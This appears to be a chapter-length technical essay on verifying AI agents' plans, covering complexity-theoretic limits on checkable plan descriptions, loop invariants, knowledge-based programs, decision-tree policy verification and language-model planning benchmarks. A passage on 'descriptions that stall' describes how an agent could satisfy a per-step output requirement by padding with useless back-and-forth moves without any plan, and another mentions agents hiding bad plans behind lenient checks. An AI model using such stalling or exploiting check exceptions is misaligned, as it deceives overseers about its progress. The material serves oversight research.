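Satisfiability (SAT) solvers can often solve large cases, so an overseer might let the checker call one. Suppose the solver answered any question in NP instantly and correctly. If every solvable task then had a short description that the checker accepts, PSPACE would be contained in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

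Bäckström and Jonsson prove a general version of this. Let C be any complexity class, and suppose a checker can get the answer to any problem in C in one step. If every solvable task has a plan with a polynomial-size description that yields the actions one after another, each in polynomial time, and if checking these descriptions is in NP with the help of C, then every problem in PSPACE is in NP with the help of C. If C is in the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy would then collapse, meaning that all its levels from some point up would be the same, which most complexity theorists don't expect. Liberatore had already made the same argument for any PSPACE-hard problem whose solutions can be checked within the hierarchy.

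The general version also covers automaton plans, the procedures with parameters from the last section. The problem of checking them is on the second level of the hierarchy, so if every solvable task had an automaton plan of polynomial size, all of PSPACE would be on the third level. Some solvable tasks therefore probably have no automaton plan of polynomial size either.

An overseer could also prepare for a whole domain in advance. In a warehouse, for example, the variables and actions stay the same while the starting state and the goal change with each order. Someone could study the domain for as long as they like and write a handbook of polynomial size for the checker. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that such preparation can't put planning in NP for every domain unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. If every solvable task had a short certificate that a checker could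 verify quickly with the handbook, planning would be in NP after such preparation. So, unless the hierarchy collapses, some solvable tasks have no such certificate. Bäckström and Jonsson use the same result to explain why stored plans, macro libraries and hand-written control rules speed up some planners but can't make planning easy in general.

### A plan that answers a logic question

Guess and check relies on the difficulty of telling whether a task has a plan. An overseer may already know that the task is solvable and only want to be sure that the agent's plan works. Confirming this can also be hard, as it is for a set of tasks that Bäckström and Jonsson built for a related purpose.

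The tasks encode 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

In the planning task for a formula, the first action has to be either "claim satisfiable" or "claim unsatisfiable". Each blocks the other, and the rest of the plan has to prove the claim:

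- After "claim satisfiable", the agent sets the variables. It then goes through the clauses in order and points to a true part in each.
- After "claim unsatisfiable", the variables act as a binary counter that runs through all 2ⁿ assignments. Before each counting step, the agent has to point to a clause that is false under the current assignment. It has to do so once more after the last step.

With three variables, there are eight clauses that use all of them, and each rules out one of the eight assignments. For example, "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" rules out the assignment where all three are false. A formula with all eight clauses is unsatisfiable, and its plan has 17 actions: the claim that it is unsatisfiable, eight actions that point to a false clause, seven counting steps, and a final action that achieves the goal. If "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is missing, this plan can't continue after the claim, because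 every variable starts false and none of the remaining clauses is false under that assignment. The agent has to claim instead that the formula is satisfiable, and can prove it in 11 actions altogether.

Each of these tasks has a plan, and the first action of any plan shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Bäckström and Jonsson conclude that P would equal NP if a single algorithm could take any solvable task and quickly produce the actions of some plan, either in order or on request. They compare the planner to a theorem prover that first states a theorem and then proves it.

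The plans also have short descriptions. For an unsatisfiable formula, the description can be "claim unsatisfiable, then go through all assignments and point to the first false clause each time". A person can understand this loop immediately, but it reaches the goal only if the formula is unsatisfiable, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments to test.

A certificate could replace the testing, but some formulas probably have no short one. If every unsatisfiable formula had a certificate that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions where every "no" answer has a short certificate. Most researchers doubt that too. The proofs that the SAT Competition requires don't show that short certificates always exist, because those proofs can be extremely long. So an overseer who knows that a plan exists and can read a short description of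 one may still have no quick way to confirm that the description is right.

### Looking up a single action

An overseer who can't check a whole plan might still want to look up individual actions in it, which macro plans allow. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that if every solvable task had a plan with a short description that allowed such lookups, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This result is stronger than the guess-and-check argument in one respect, because it holds even if nobody verifies the descriptions.

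The proof uses one task for each number of variables, n. Each task has only one plan, which goes through every 3SAT formula with n variables and tests it under every assignment. After testing a formula, the plan reports "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" in a single action. With three variables and the eight clauses from the example, there are 2⁸ = 256 formulas, and the plan uses 91 actions for each. If the formulas are numbered from 0, the report on formula i is action number 91i + 90, so looking up action 9,190 shows whether formula 100 is satisfiable.

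For larger n, the plan becomes extremely long. Ten variables allow 960 clauses with three different variables, and so about 10²⁸⁹ formulas, but the planning task still needs only 1,939 variables. A short description of the plan with fast lookup would be a cheat sheet for all of those formulas at once. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if such cheat sheets existed for every n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

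Some solvable tasks therefore have no polynomial-size macro plan. Such a plan always allows fast lookup, so if every solvable task had one, the hierarchy would collapse in the same way. This limit holds no matter how good the agent is at finding macros.

Producing the actions in order is much easier. In the task that tests all formulas, only one action is possible in each state, so a program can produce the plan by keeping track of the current state and always taking that action. The program has no fast way to skip to a later action.

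### Descriptions that stall

Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether every solvable task has a plan with a short description that produces the actions in order, taking polynomial time for each. They found large groups of tasks in which every solvable task has such a plan, but in these groups the descriptions don't help a checker.

In one group of tasks, the agent never has a choice of action, so "take the only possible action" describes the plan completely. Bylander's translation of computations into planning tasks produces such tasks, so deciding whether following this instruction ever leads to the goal is PSPACE-complete. An overseer may know exactly what the agent will do at each step and still have no quick way to tell whether the agent will reach the goal.

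A stranger example uses reversible tasks, in which any action can be undone by another. The description is a program with two parts that run at the same time. One part searches for the next step of a shortest plan, which may take exponentially long. Meanwhile, the other part repeatedly outputs a useless action and then the action that undoes it, such as moving block C to the table and back in a blocks task. When the search finds the next step, the program outputs it and starts searching for the one after.

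This program meets the formal requirements because it is short, each action arrives on time, and the sequence eventually reaches the goal if the task has a plan. Bäckström and Jonsson call the algorithm nonsense "to some extent", because one part does the whole search and the other only produces actions to fill the time. It still illustrates a danger for oversight, since an agent required to supply a program that outputs the next legal action within one second can comply without having a plan. An overseer who watches the first million actions would see block C moving back and forth and could not tell how much longer the search would take.

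### Asking for states instead of actions

The form of a description affects how hard it is to check. Liberatore compares four forms, all based on circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates that computes an output from an input, and a small circuit can be evaluated quickly. The last column of the table shows how hard it is to decide whether a task has a plan that can be described within a given polynomial size.

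| Form | Input to the circuit | Output | Finding out whether a small description exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time/state | step number | state at that step | complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
| Time/action | step number | action at that step | PSPACE-complete |
| Next state | current state | following state | PSPACE-complete |
| Next action | current state | action to take | PSPACE-complete |

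The time/state form is easier to check because each step can be tested separately. To test step t, the checker computes the states at t and t + 1 and looks for an action that leads from one to the other. The number of a single failing step is enough to prove a description wrong. In the time/action form, the checker can't determine whether action t is legal without the state at that point, which may depend on all the earlier actions.

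For the 64-variable counter, the time/state circuit is trivial, since the state after t steps is the number t in binary.

An overseer therefore has reason to ask for states wherever the agent can supply them compactly. Anyone who finds a faulty step can then quickly show that it is faulty, though it can still be hard to make sure there are none.

The time/state form also can't cover every solvable task, unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Liberatore shows that all four forms fail on some solvable tasks, unless NP problems become easy after a certain kind of advance preparation. His proof also uses a task whose only plan goes through all formulas. The agent has to announce whether each formula is satisfiable before testing it, and a wrong announcement blocks the plan later. The actions in his tasks can carry out any polynomial-time computation, while Bäckström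 and Jonsson obtained their limits for STRIPS, where actions are much simpler.

### What a rule of checkable plans would cost

Suppose an overseer lets an agent act only on plans that pass a sound and fast check. The checker rejects every plan that fails in the world model, so the limits on short descriptions don't weaken this protection. Unless NP equals PSPACE, however, the check is incomplete, meaning that for some solvable tasks even a perfectly honest agent can't submit anything that passes.

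A missing certificate is weak evidence of bad intentions, because the agent may have a good plan that doesn't fit the required form, have no plan, or be hiding something. The overseer can't tell which from the absence alone. Accepting plans that merely look plausible as well would be a mistake. It would let some good plans through, but the check would no longer be sound, because an agent with a bad plan could use the same exception.

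The overseer can instead refuse such tasks or allow more time for checking. It can also accept several forms of certificate, because a task without a short macro plan may still have a time/state description that is easy to verify. Each new form can make some tasks checkable, but no collection of forms with one fast checker can do so for all of them.

It is unclear how often this would matter in practice. The theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use tasks designed to encode logic problems. They don't establish how common such tasks are in offices or warehouses, or how large a task has to be before its plans have no short description that can be checked. They also don't apply when plans have polynomial length, because the explicit plan is then a short certificate. An agent that runs 200 commands can list them, if the world model describes what each command does.

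Bäckström and Jonsson don't expect a robot or an industrial plant to need exponentially long plans. But they point out that hardware and software can go through very long sequences of steps in a short time, and that engineers may need to verify that such a system never reaches a forbidden state. An agent that issues 200 commands on a computer can run into the same problem if one of those commands starts a script with nested loops.

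All the limits except the one from the counting argument also depend on unproven assumptions, such as NP and PSPACE being different. Liberatore shows why these limits are hard to prove without such assumptions. If P equalled PSPACE, a fast program could compute any action of a suitable plan, and every solvable task would have a short description in all four of his forms. Proving without assumptions that some task lacks such a description would therefore also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which researchers have failed to do for decades. The guess-and-check argument also applies only when the agent sends its evidence once and then answers no questions, so it doesn't rule out a checker that interacts with the agent.

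Another reply is that some descriptions don't need checking because they are correct by construction. Bäckström and Jonsson acknowledge that their limit on checkable descriptions is irrelevant then. For example, if a verified program generates the macro plan for a 3S task, nobody has to check the result.

With an untrusted agent, though, the overseer has to know that the description came from the reliable method. If a fast program can recognise this from the description alone, then the description's form is a certificate, and guess and check applies to it. If not, the overseer has to run the reliable method without the agent, which may take as long as solving the task. Some guarantees are also conditional. In a task without choices, "Take the only possible action" is certain to reach the goal only if the task has a plan, and the overseer can't quickly determine whether it does.

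## Plans with branches and loops

A macro plan specifies every action in advance. An agent that repairs a machine usually can't use such a plan, because its next action depends on what it finds. Suppose it has to get 20 components working and can test and repair each one. The natural plan is to test component 1, repair it if it is broken, then test component 2, and so on.

If the agent writes this plan as a tree, each test is followed by two copies of the rest of the plan, one for "works" and one for "broken". The tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 branches, although no run takes more than 40 actions. Bäckström and colleagues point out that plans which branch on observations often have exponentially many branches of moderate length, and that different branches can often share parts. In the repair plan, both branches after a test continue identically, so 20 lines are enough, each saying "test component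 i, and repair it if it is broken", for i from 1 to 20.

The short version is also easier to check. For each line i, the checker confirms that if components 1 to i − 1 work before the line runs, components 1 to i work after it, whatever the test shows. Each line has two cases, so 40 small checks cover all million branches.

### Policies and controllers

If the agent can see the whole state, its policy can be a table with one row per state. With 20 true-or-false variables, the table has 1,048,576 rows, so the policy needs a long description unless a short program can compute the rows.

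An agent that sees only part of the state also has to use what it observed earlier. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, describe three common forms of policy for this situation:

- The policy can list an action for every history of actions and observations. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of observations.
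- It can list an action for every belief state, which is the set of states that the agent considers possible. With n variables there are 2ⁿ states, and so 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 belief states.
- It can be a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of memory states. The memory state determines the action, and the observation determines the next memory state.

A controller for a robot that patrols a corridor needs only two memory states, "going left" and "going right", and switches between them when the robot reaches a wall. Zanuttini and colleagues consider controllers hard for people to read. A program can check a small controller by following every combination of memory state and world state. With 1,000 positions in the corridor, there are 2,000 combinations. But if n variables describe the world, each memory state can combine with 2ⁿ world states, and the program must have a way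 to avoid visiting them all.

### Proving that a loop works

A plan with a loop may run for longer than anyone can simulate, or never stop. The usual proof that such a plan works combines an inductive invariant with a ranking function. Here, the invariant must hold before the first pass, and every pass must preserve it. The ranking function assigns each state a whole number, zero or greater, that falls with every pass. Since the number can't fall below zero, the loop must stop.

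Take a world of stacked blocks where the goal is to have nothing on block x. The plan is:

While anything sits above x, put the topmost such block on the table.

The invariant is that the blocks form ordinary towers. Each block stands on the table or on one other block, no block carries more than one, and anyone who follows a tower downwards reaches the table. The ranking function is the number of blocks above x. The checker has to confirm four things:

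1. The blocks form ordinary towers at the start.
2. If they do, and something is above x, the next action is legal and leaves ordinary towers. The topmost block has nothing on it, so the agent can pick it up, and putting it on the table starts a new tower of one block.
3. Each pass lowers the number of blocks above x. The topmost block leaves the tower, the others stay where they are, and nothing joins them, so the number falls by exactly one.
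4. When the loop stops, the plan has reached the goal. The loop stops only when nothing is above x.

If three blocks are above x, the number goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. The argument doesn't depend on how many blocks there are, so it is the same for five blocks or five million. Executing the plan still takes five million moves in the larger case, but the checker doesn't have to simulate any of them.

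The plan depends on this invariant. Without it, the state could contain a ring, with A on x, B on A and x on B. No block would then be topmost, and the agent would have nothing to move.

The ranking function also gives an upper bound on how many steps the plan can take. For the 64-variable binary counter, the function could be the number of steps left, which starts at about 18 quintillion. The proof that the counter eventually stops is short, but the overseer can see from the starting value that the plan would take too long to wait for.

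If the arm in the world model can lose its grip and leave a block where it was, the number of blocks above x may stay the same, and the third check fails. The overseer might then settle for a weaker claim, such as one about the average number of attempts needed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, clearing five blocks takes about 5.6 attempts on average.

The agent has to find a good invariant, which can be difficult. If the task has a fixed set of true-or-false variables and the agent writes the invariant as a formula, the checker can use a SAT solver to look for a state that satisfies the invariant but leads to an illegal action or to a state that violates the invariant. This check covers every pass through the loop at once, though it can still be hard. For the plan in the last section that points to a false clause under every assignment, the check includes deciding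 whether that plan's formula is satisfiable. If a plan has to work for any number of blocks, a SAT solver isn't enough, and the agent has to supply a formal proof that a program like Isabelle can check.

### One program for a family of tasks

The plan for clearing x is a generalised plan, one program that solves a whole family of tasks. The overseer checks the proof once. For each new task, the checker only has to confirm that the task belongs to the family, here by going through the list of blocks to make sure they form ordinary towers. This suits an agent that does the same kind of job many times.

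A family can also be too broad to be useful. "Search for a plan, then carry it out" is a generalised plan for every solvable STRIPS task, but the checker can confirm that a new task belongs to that family only by finding out whether the task has a plan.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No one can build a checker that takes any program, without a proof, and works out whether it does its job, though an overseer might prefer one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

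Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. They could then write a program D that reads the text of another program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case.

The same limit applies to plans. For any program P, the plan "run P, then clear block x" clears x if and only if P halts. A checker that could decide whether any given plan clears x could therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this limit to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

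These theorems assume that programs can use unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever. A checker could run the program to see which happens, but this could take too long, because even eight bytes of memory can hold 18 quintillion different values.

The theorems still allow a checker that is sound but incomplete, such as a proof checker. It only confirms that each line of the submitted proof follows from earlier ones and doesn't determine for itself whether a loop stops, so an agent that submits "run P, then clear block x" has to include a proof that P stops.

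Some correct programs have no proof of correctness, whichever sound proof system the overseer chooses. If every program that runs forever had a proof that it does, we could determine whether any program P halts by running P while searching through all possible proofs that it never stops, since either the run or the search would eventually give the answer. But the halting problem is unsolvable, so some of these proofs cannot exist. An agent whose plan has no proof can often choose another plan, so the effort of writing proofs is probably the bigger obstacle in practice.

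### Restricted languages

An overseer can also require plans in a language that can't express programs that are hard to check. If the only permitted loop is "repeat k times", and k is fixed before the loop begins, every program stops, so the plan doesn't need a ranking function. The plan for clearing x fits this language, because the agent can count the blocks above x and repeat the move that many times. The checker still needs evidence that the program reaches the goal.

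Robot programmers often use behaviour trees, whose leaves are tests and actions and whose inner nodes determine the order in which the robot tries them. *BehaVerify* (2026) describes a tool that translates these trees into the input language of a model checker, a program that determines whether any reachable state violates a given condition. The leaves can also be neural networks. In one example, a network with four inputs chooses the robot's action. The tool runs the network on all 10,000 combinations of inputs and stores the results in a table, so the model checker doesn't have to analyse the network. With eight inputs of the same kind, the table would have 100 million rows.

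### Knowledge-based programs

Even when a restriction guarantees that the checker will reach an answer, the checker can still have far too much work to do. This happens with knowledge-based programs, whose tests depend on what the agent knows. Zanuttini and colleagues give one for Minesweeper, where the player must click on every square without a mine. In plain words, the program is "until you know that you have finished, click on every square that you know has no mine". Suppose a board has four rows and two mines, and a clue shows that both mines touch a certain square in row 3. The agent can then click on every square in row 1, because none of them touches row 3.

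The repair plan can also be a knowledge-based program: "for each component, test it if you don't know whether it works, then repair it if you know it is broken". Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give an example with three components, where the agent knows at the start that component 1 works exactly when 2 and 3 both work, and that 2 and 3 don't both work. The agent can infer that component 1 is broken, so it repairs 1 without a test. It then tests component 2. If 2 works, component 3 must be broken, and the agent repairs 3 without a test. Otherwise it repairs 2 and tests 3.

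They compare these programs with standard policies, which branch only on the latest observation. A standard policy for the three components has to spell out the steps above. Those steps would have to change if the agent started with different knowledge, but the knowledge-based program would stay the same.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, Lang and Zanuttini (2012) explain why the saving can be enormous by counting configurations. A standard policy of length L with n variables can be in at most L × 2ⁿ configurations, each consisting of a position in the policy and a value for every variable. If it runs for longer than that, it must repeat a configuration and may never stop. The configuration of a knowledge-based program also includes what the agent knows, which has 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 possibilities.

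Lang and Zanuttini constructed a short program that goes through all of these possibilities. Six variables give 64 states, and the agent's knowledge consists of which of them are still possible. Recording this takes 64 yes-or-no entries, so the program can use the agent's knowledge as a 64-digit counter that changes one digit at a time. It passes through 18 quintillion knowledge states, as many as the steps of the 64-variable binary counter. The program needs about 25 variables, including helper variables. A standard policy with 25 variables would have to be hundreds of billions of symbols long to run for that many steps and be guaranteed to stop.

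Even without loops, knowledge-based programs are shorter than standard policies for some tasks, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time with the polynomial-size advice that Karp and Lipton studied, a string that depends only on the input's length. The proof in the 2013 paper uses a program that learns a hidden 3SAT formula through tests, then either finds a satisfying assignment or establishes that there is none. A short standard policy without loops that did the same would be a fast method for solving all 3SAT formulas of that size.

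The agent pays for the shorter program when it executes it, because it has to work out what it knows before it can choose a branch. Zanuttini and colleagues show that one step takes a number of SAT-solver calls that grows only logarithmically, which they consider reasonable for many applications. Checking the whole program in advance can be much harder:

| Plan | Deciding whether it always reaches the goal |
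|---|---|
| Standard policy without loops | in coNP |
| Knowledge-based program without loops | complete for Π₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Standard policy with loops | PSPACE-complete |
| Knowledge-based program with loops | EXPSPACE-complete |

Checking whether a standard policy without loops is correct is in coNP, because a single failing run proves that the policy is faulty, and the checker can replay that run quickly.

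A failing run of a loop-free knowledge-based program is also short, but to replay it, the checker has to answer satisfiability questions about what the agent knew at each test. Checking that such a program always succeeds is therefore in Π₂ᵖ, the same class as checking automaton plans. Lang and Zanuttini prove that it is also as hard as any problem in the class. They turn a question of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes this test?" into a program that reads the variables in x one at a time. The program's goal is that the agent does not know that the test fails. After reading x, the agent knows nothing about y, so it reaches the goal exactly when some y passes. The program therefore always succeeds exactly when the answer to the question is "yes".

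A standard policy with loops can run for exponentially many steps, but checking it only requires storing the current configuration and a step counter, so the problem is in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard because "take the applicable action with the lowest number until you reach the goal" is such a policy.

Checking a knowledge-based program with loops is in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A loop that starts two passes with the same knowledge can repeat forever, so a loop that is certain to stop has fewer than 2^(2ⁿ) passes. The checker can count that many passes with 2ⁿ binary digits and store the agent's knowledge as a list of at most 2ⁿ states.

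To prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, Lang and Zanuttini start from planning without observations, where a single list of actions has to work from every possible starting state. Deciding whether such a list exists is EXPSPACE-complete. They write a program that tries random actions until the agent knows it has reached the original goal, or until the slow counter runs out. The program's goal is to fail at the original task, so it always succeeds exactly when that task has no plan. The proof needs only one loop, and it holds even if the program is already known to stop.

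This limit doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. Complexity theorists have proved that EXPSPACE is larger than PSPACE, and therefore larger than P and NP. So no polynomial-time checker can decide whether every program of this kind works, and no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every correct program. An agent may still be able to prove that a particular program works.

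Lang and Zanuttini give the example of sending plans to a rover on a distant planet, where short messages are valuable. An overseer who worries more about checking a plan than about transmitting it could ask for a standard policy, or at least a program without loops.

### Small decision trees

Agents often learn policies by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. These policies are usually neural networks, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls their lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deployment. A decision tree is easier to analyse. Each inner node compares a variable with a number, and each leaf gives an action.

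The tree may need to be large if the policy has to be optimal. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* with a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with four layers of tests, while a tree with two layers takes 13.3 steps. In a model with 1.5 million states, they reduced a tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 in 30 minutes, losing about 1% in performance. Another model's tree shrank only from 841 nodes to 452 in an hour. They prove that finding the best small tree is NP-hard, using the same exact-cover problem that made the robot patrols hard to check.

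The size of a decision tree also depends on which tests it can use. In a fruit-picking example from *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), the default method produced a tree with 15 layers. A program found a small tree, "pick whichever fruit has the most left", within a minute, but only after someone had added tests for which fruit had the most left and the program was free to choose a policy that fitted them.

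A small tree is easy to read, but the checker still has to work out what happens when the agent follows it for many steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) measured how long this takes for trees with seven layers, which have at most 128 leaves. Their verifier starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces, each with a single action. The verifier then calculates which states the agent can reach from each piece in one step, encloses them in a new shape, and repeats. The shapes may be slightly too large, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, but a "safe" verdict is a proof within the world model.

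König and colleagues tried two standard test problems. In MountainCarContinuous, a car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. Verification took a median of 23 seconds on a graphics processor. None of the original trees passed. The researchers then retrained them, starting half of the practice runs from situations where the proof had failed. In 53 of 60 attempts, this produced a tree that provably gets the car to the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Retraining without these situations succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts.

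In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, verification took a median of 180 seconds. The original trees were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average, and retraining raised this to at least 92.7. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 attempts ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The tree's tests keep cutting the boxes into more pieces, much as every test in the repair plan doubled the number of branches. An inductive invariant, if someone found one, could avoid this. It would be a safe region that contains all the starting states and that the cart never leaves in a single step, so one check would cover any number of steps.

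Ordinary testing would have missed some of the failures. One CartPole tree scored almost perfectly but failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. A test with 1,000 random starts has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure.

Sometimes an overseer verifies a tree that imitates a neural network, while the agent continues to use the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) bounds the extra risk this creates. If the tree and the network disagree in a fraction ε of cases and a run lasts H steps, the network's probability of failure is at most H × ε higher than the tree's. With 2% disagreement and 50 steps, H × ε is 1, so the network could fail every time without exceeding the bound. In simulations of 10,000 runs, the failure rates differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but sampling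 could miss rare failures like those in CartPole. The extra risk disappears if the agent follows the verified tree itself.

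## What language models produce when asked for checkable plans

Most AI agents today run on language models. A language model can write a list of actions, a recursive procedure, a program with a loop or a formal proof, so it can attempt most of the forms described so far. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often the results are correct.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), accuracy fell sharply beyond about eight disks, where the models broke the rules or repeated positions. The models also wrote less on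 puzzles far beyond their ability. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limitations in reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Each move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a model limited to 64,000 tokens of output can write the 12-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not the 13-disk one (about 82,000). The 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves and would need about 328,000 tokens.

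Lawsen therefore asked for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the 15-disk solution when called. He gave this prompt to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. He reports "very high accuracy", with answers under 5,000 tokens.

This is weak evidence. Lawsen gives no success rate or number of trials, and he acknowledges that his budget was too small for a statistically strong test. The recursive solution is also in many textbooks, so a model can reproduce it from memory. The length limit doesn't explain the original failures, because an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen notes that the collapse came well below the limits and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. Stopping early could explain incomplete lists, but not illegal moves.

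At 15 disks, the function's main benefit is that the model has less to write. A checker can run the function and simulate all 32,767 moves in a fraction of a second. At 64 disks, the function would be just as short, but the checker would need the bottom-up macro check described earlier.

*The Illusion of Thinking* also included a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Lawsen points out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the models were marked down for failing these cases. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. So a plan's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to find.

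### Asking for a few moves at a time

Output length does not seem to be the whole problem, because a model can fail even when it writes the solution in short pieces. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on Towers of Hanoi with three to ten disks, ten times for each size. Each request gave the current position and asked only for the next few moves. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks. In most of these trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

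Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had models make one move at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved disks through a software tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one, and they could see their full history of moves. They failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and again they often went in circles. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time. The experiment covered only one type of puzzle. It also ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed may be partly due to chance.

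The tool in this experiment checked individual moves perfectly, but a sequence of legal moves can still loop without reaching the goal. To catch these loops, the tool would also need a measure of progress, such as the ranking function in the last section. For the Tower of Hanoi, this measure could be the number of moves left to the goal.

These models could write a correct procedure for the puzzle but could not reliably carry it out themselves. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on 44 kinds of generated problem, including the Tower of Hanoi. Without access to tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% and that of GPT-5-nano, a smaller version, by 43.95%. This suits an overseer, who wants the procedure and can have an ordinary program execute it.

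These failures date from 2025 and are weak evidence about today's models. A later experiment, covered in the section on plan length, used language models to complete a million-step version of the puzzle.

### Explicit plans scored by a validator

A better test uses planning tasks that the models can't have memorised. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is a set of actions and conditions that many tasks share, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps. The models wrote explicit plans without using tools, and a plan counted only if it passed VAL, the plan validator from the first section.

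The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which removed the clues in words like "drive" and "truck". This does not affect classical planners, which ignore the meaning of names.

| Planner or model | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
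| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, is the newest model in the comparison. More recent models may well do better, so 245 is best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

Results differed widely between domains. In Spanner, where a worker collects tools and tightens nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which is about planetary exploration, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it recognised four of the eight domains, including block stacking, despite the random names, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it lost only seven tasks altogether.

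Even the best model left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. An overseer who uses VAL doesn't run the failed plans, so they waste only time and computing power. The successful plans didn't have to be compact. The longest, which GPT-5 found for an elevator task, has 1,729 steps, and a validator can simulate that many almost instantly.

### Programs for a whole domain

A generalised plan is one program for a whole family of tasks, so the model doesn't have to write each plan separately. In 2024, Silver and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe a strategy for a domain and then write it as a Python program. They ran the program on example tasks and checked the resulting plans with VAL. When a plan failed, they sent the error back to the model and asked for a correction. This worked well in five of seven domains.

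Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, found that the method did much worse on a larger set of domains, often because the strategy was already wrong before the model wrote any code. They added a stage that tests the strategy itself:

1. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode, a structured description somewhere between English and a program.
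2. The model follows the pseudocode by hand on six small tasks, and VAL checks the resulting plans.
3. If a plan fails, the model first has to identify the faulty step in the pseudocode and then correct it.
4. The model turns the best pseudocode into several Python programs, and the researchers keep the one that solves the most example tasks.

In one delivery domain, the first strategy loaded a package onto an aeroplane without unloading it from the truck. The plan validator VAL rejected the plan, and the model added the missing step.

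With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best setting solved an average of 82% of the test tasks across 17 domains, compared with 56% for the original method. In 14 domains, at least one of three attempts produced a program that solved every test task. On tasks that both could solve, the programs were faster than a standard search-based planner 97% of the time, and their plans were about 10% longer.

A perfect score on a few dozen test tasks doesn't prove that a program always works. The researchers therefore read the programs with perfect scores from DeepSeek and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and concluded that each one solves every task its domain's generator can produce, whatever the size. So testing was more reliable here than for the CartPole tree in the last section, perhaps because most of the programs are simple loops over the goals, and a larger task only adds more passes.

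The programs depended on familiar words. When the researchers disguised seven domains, for example by turning a ferry into a squirrel carrying nuts between trees, GPT-4o still solved 76% of tasks on average, the same as before. When they used names like "action_1" and "object" instead, the average fell to 35%.

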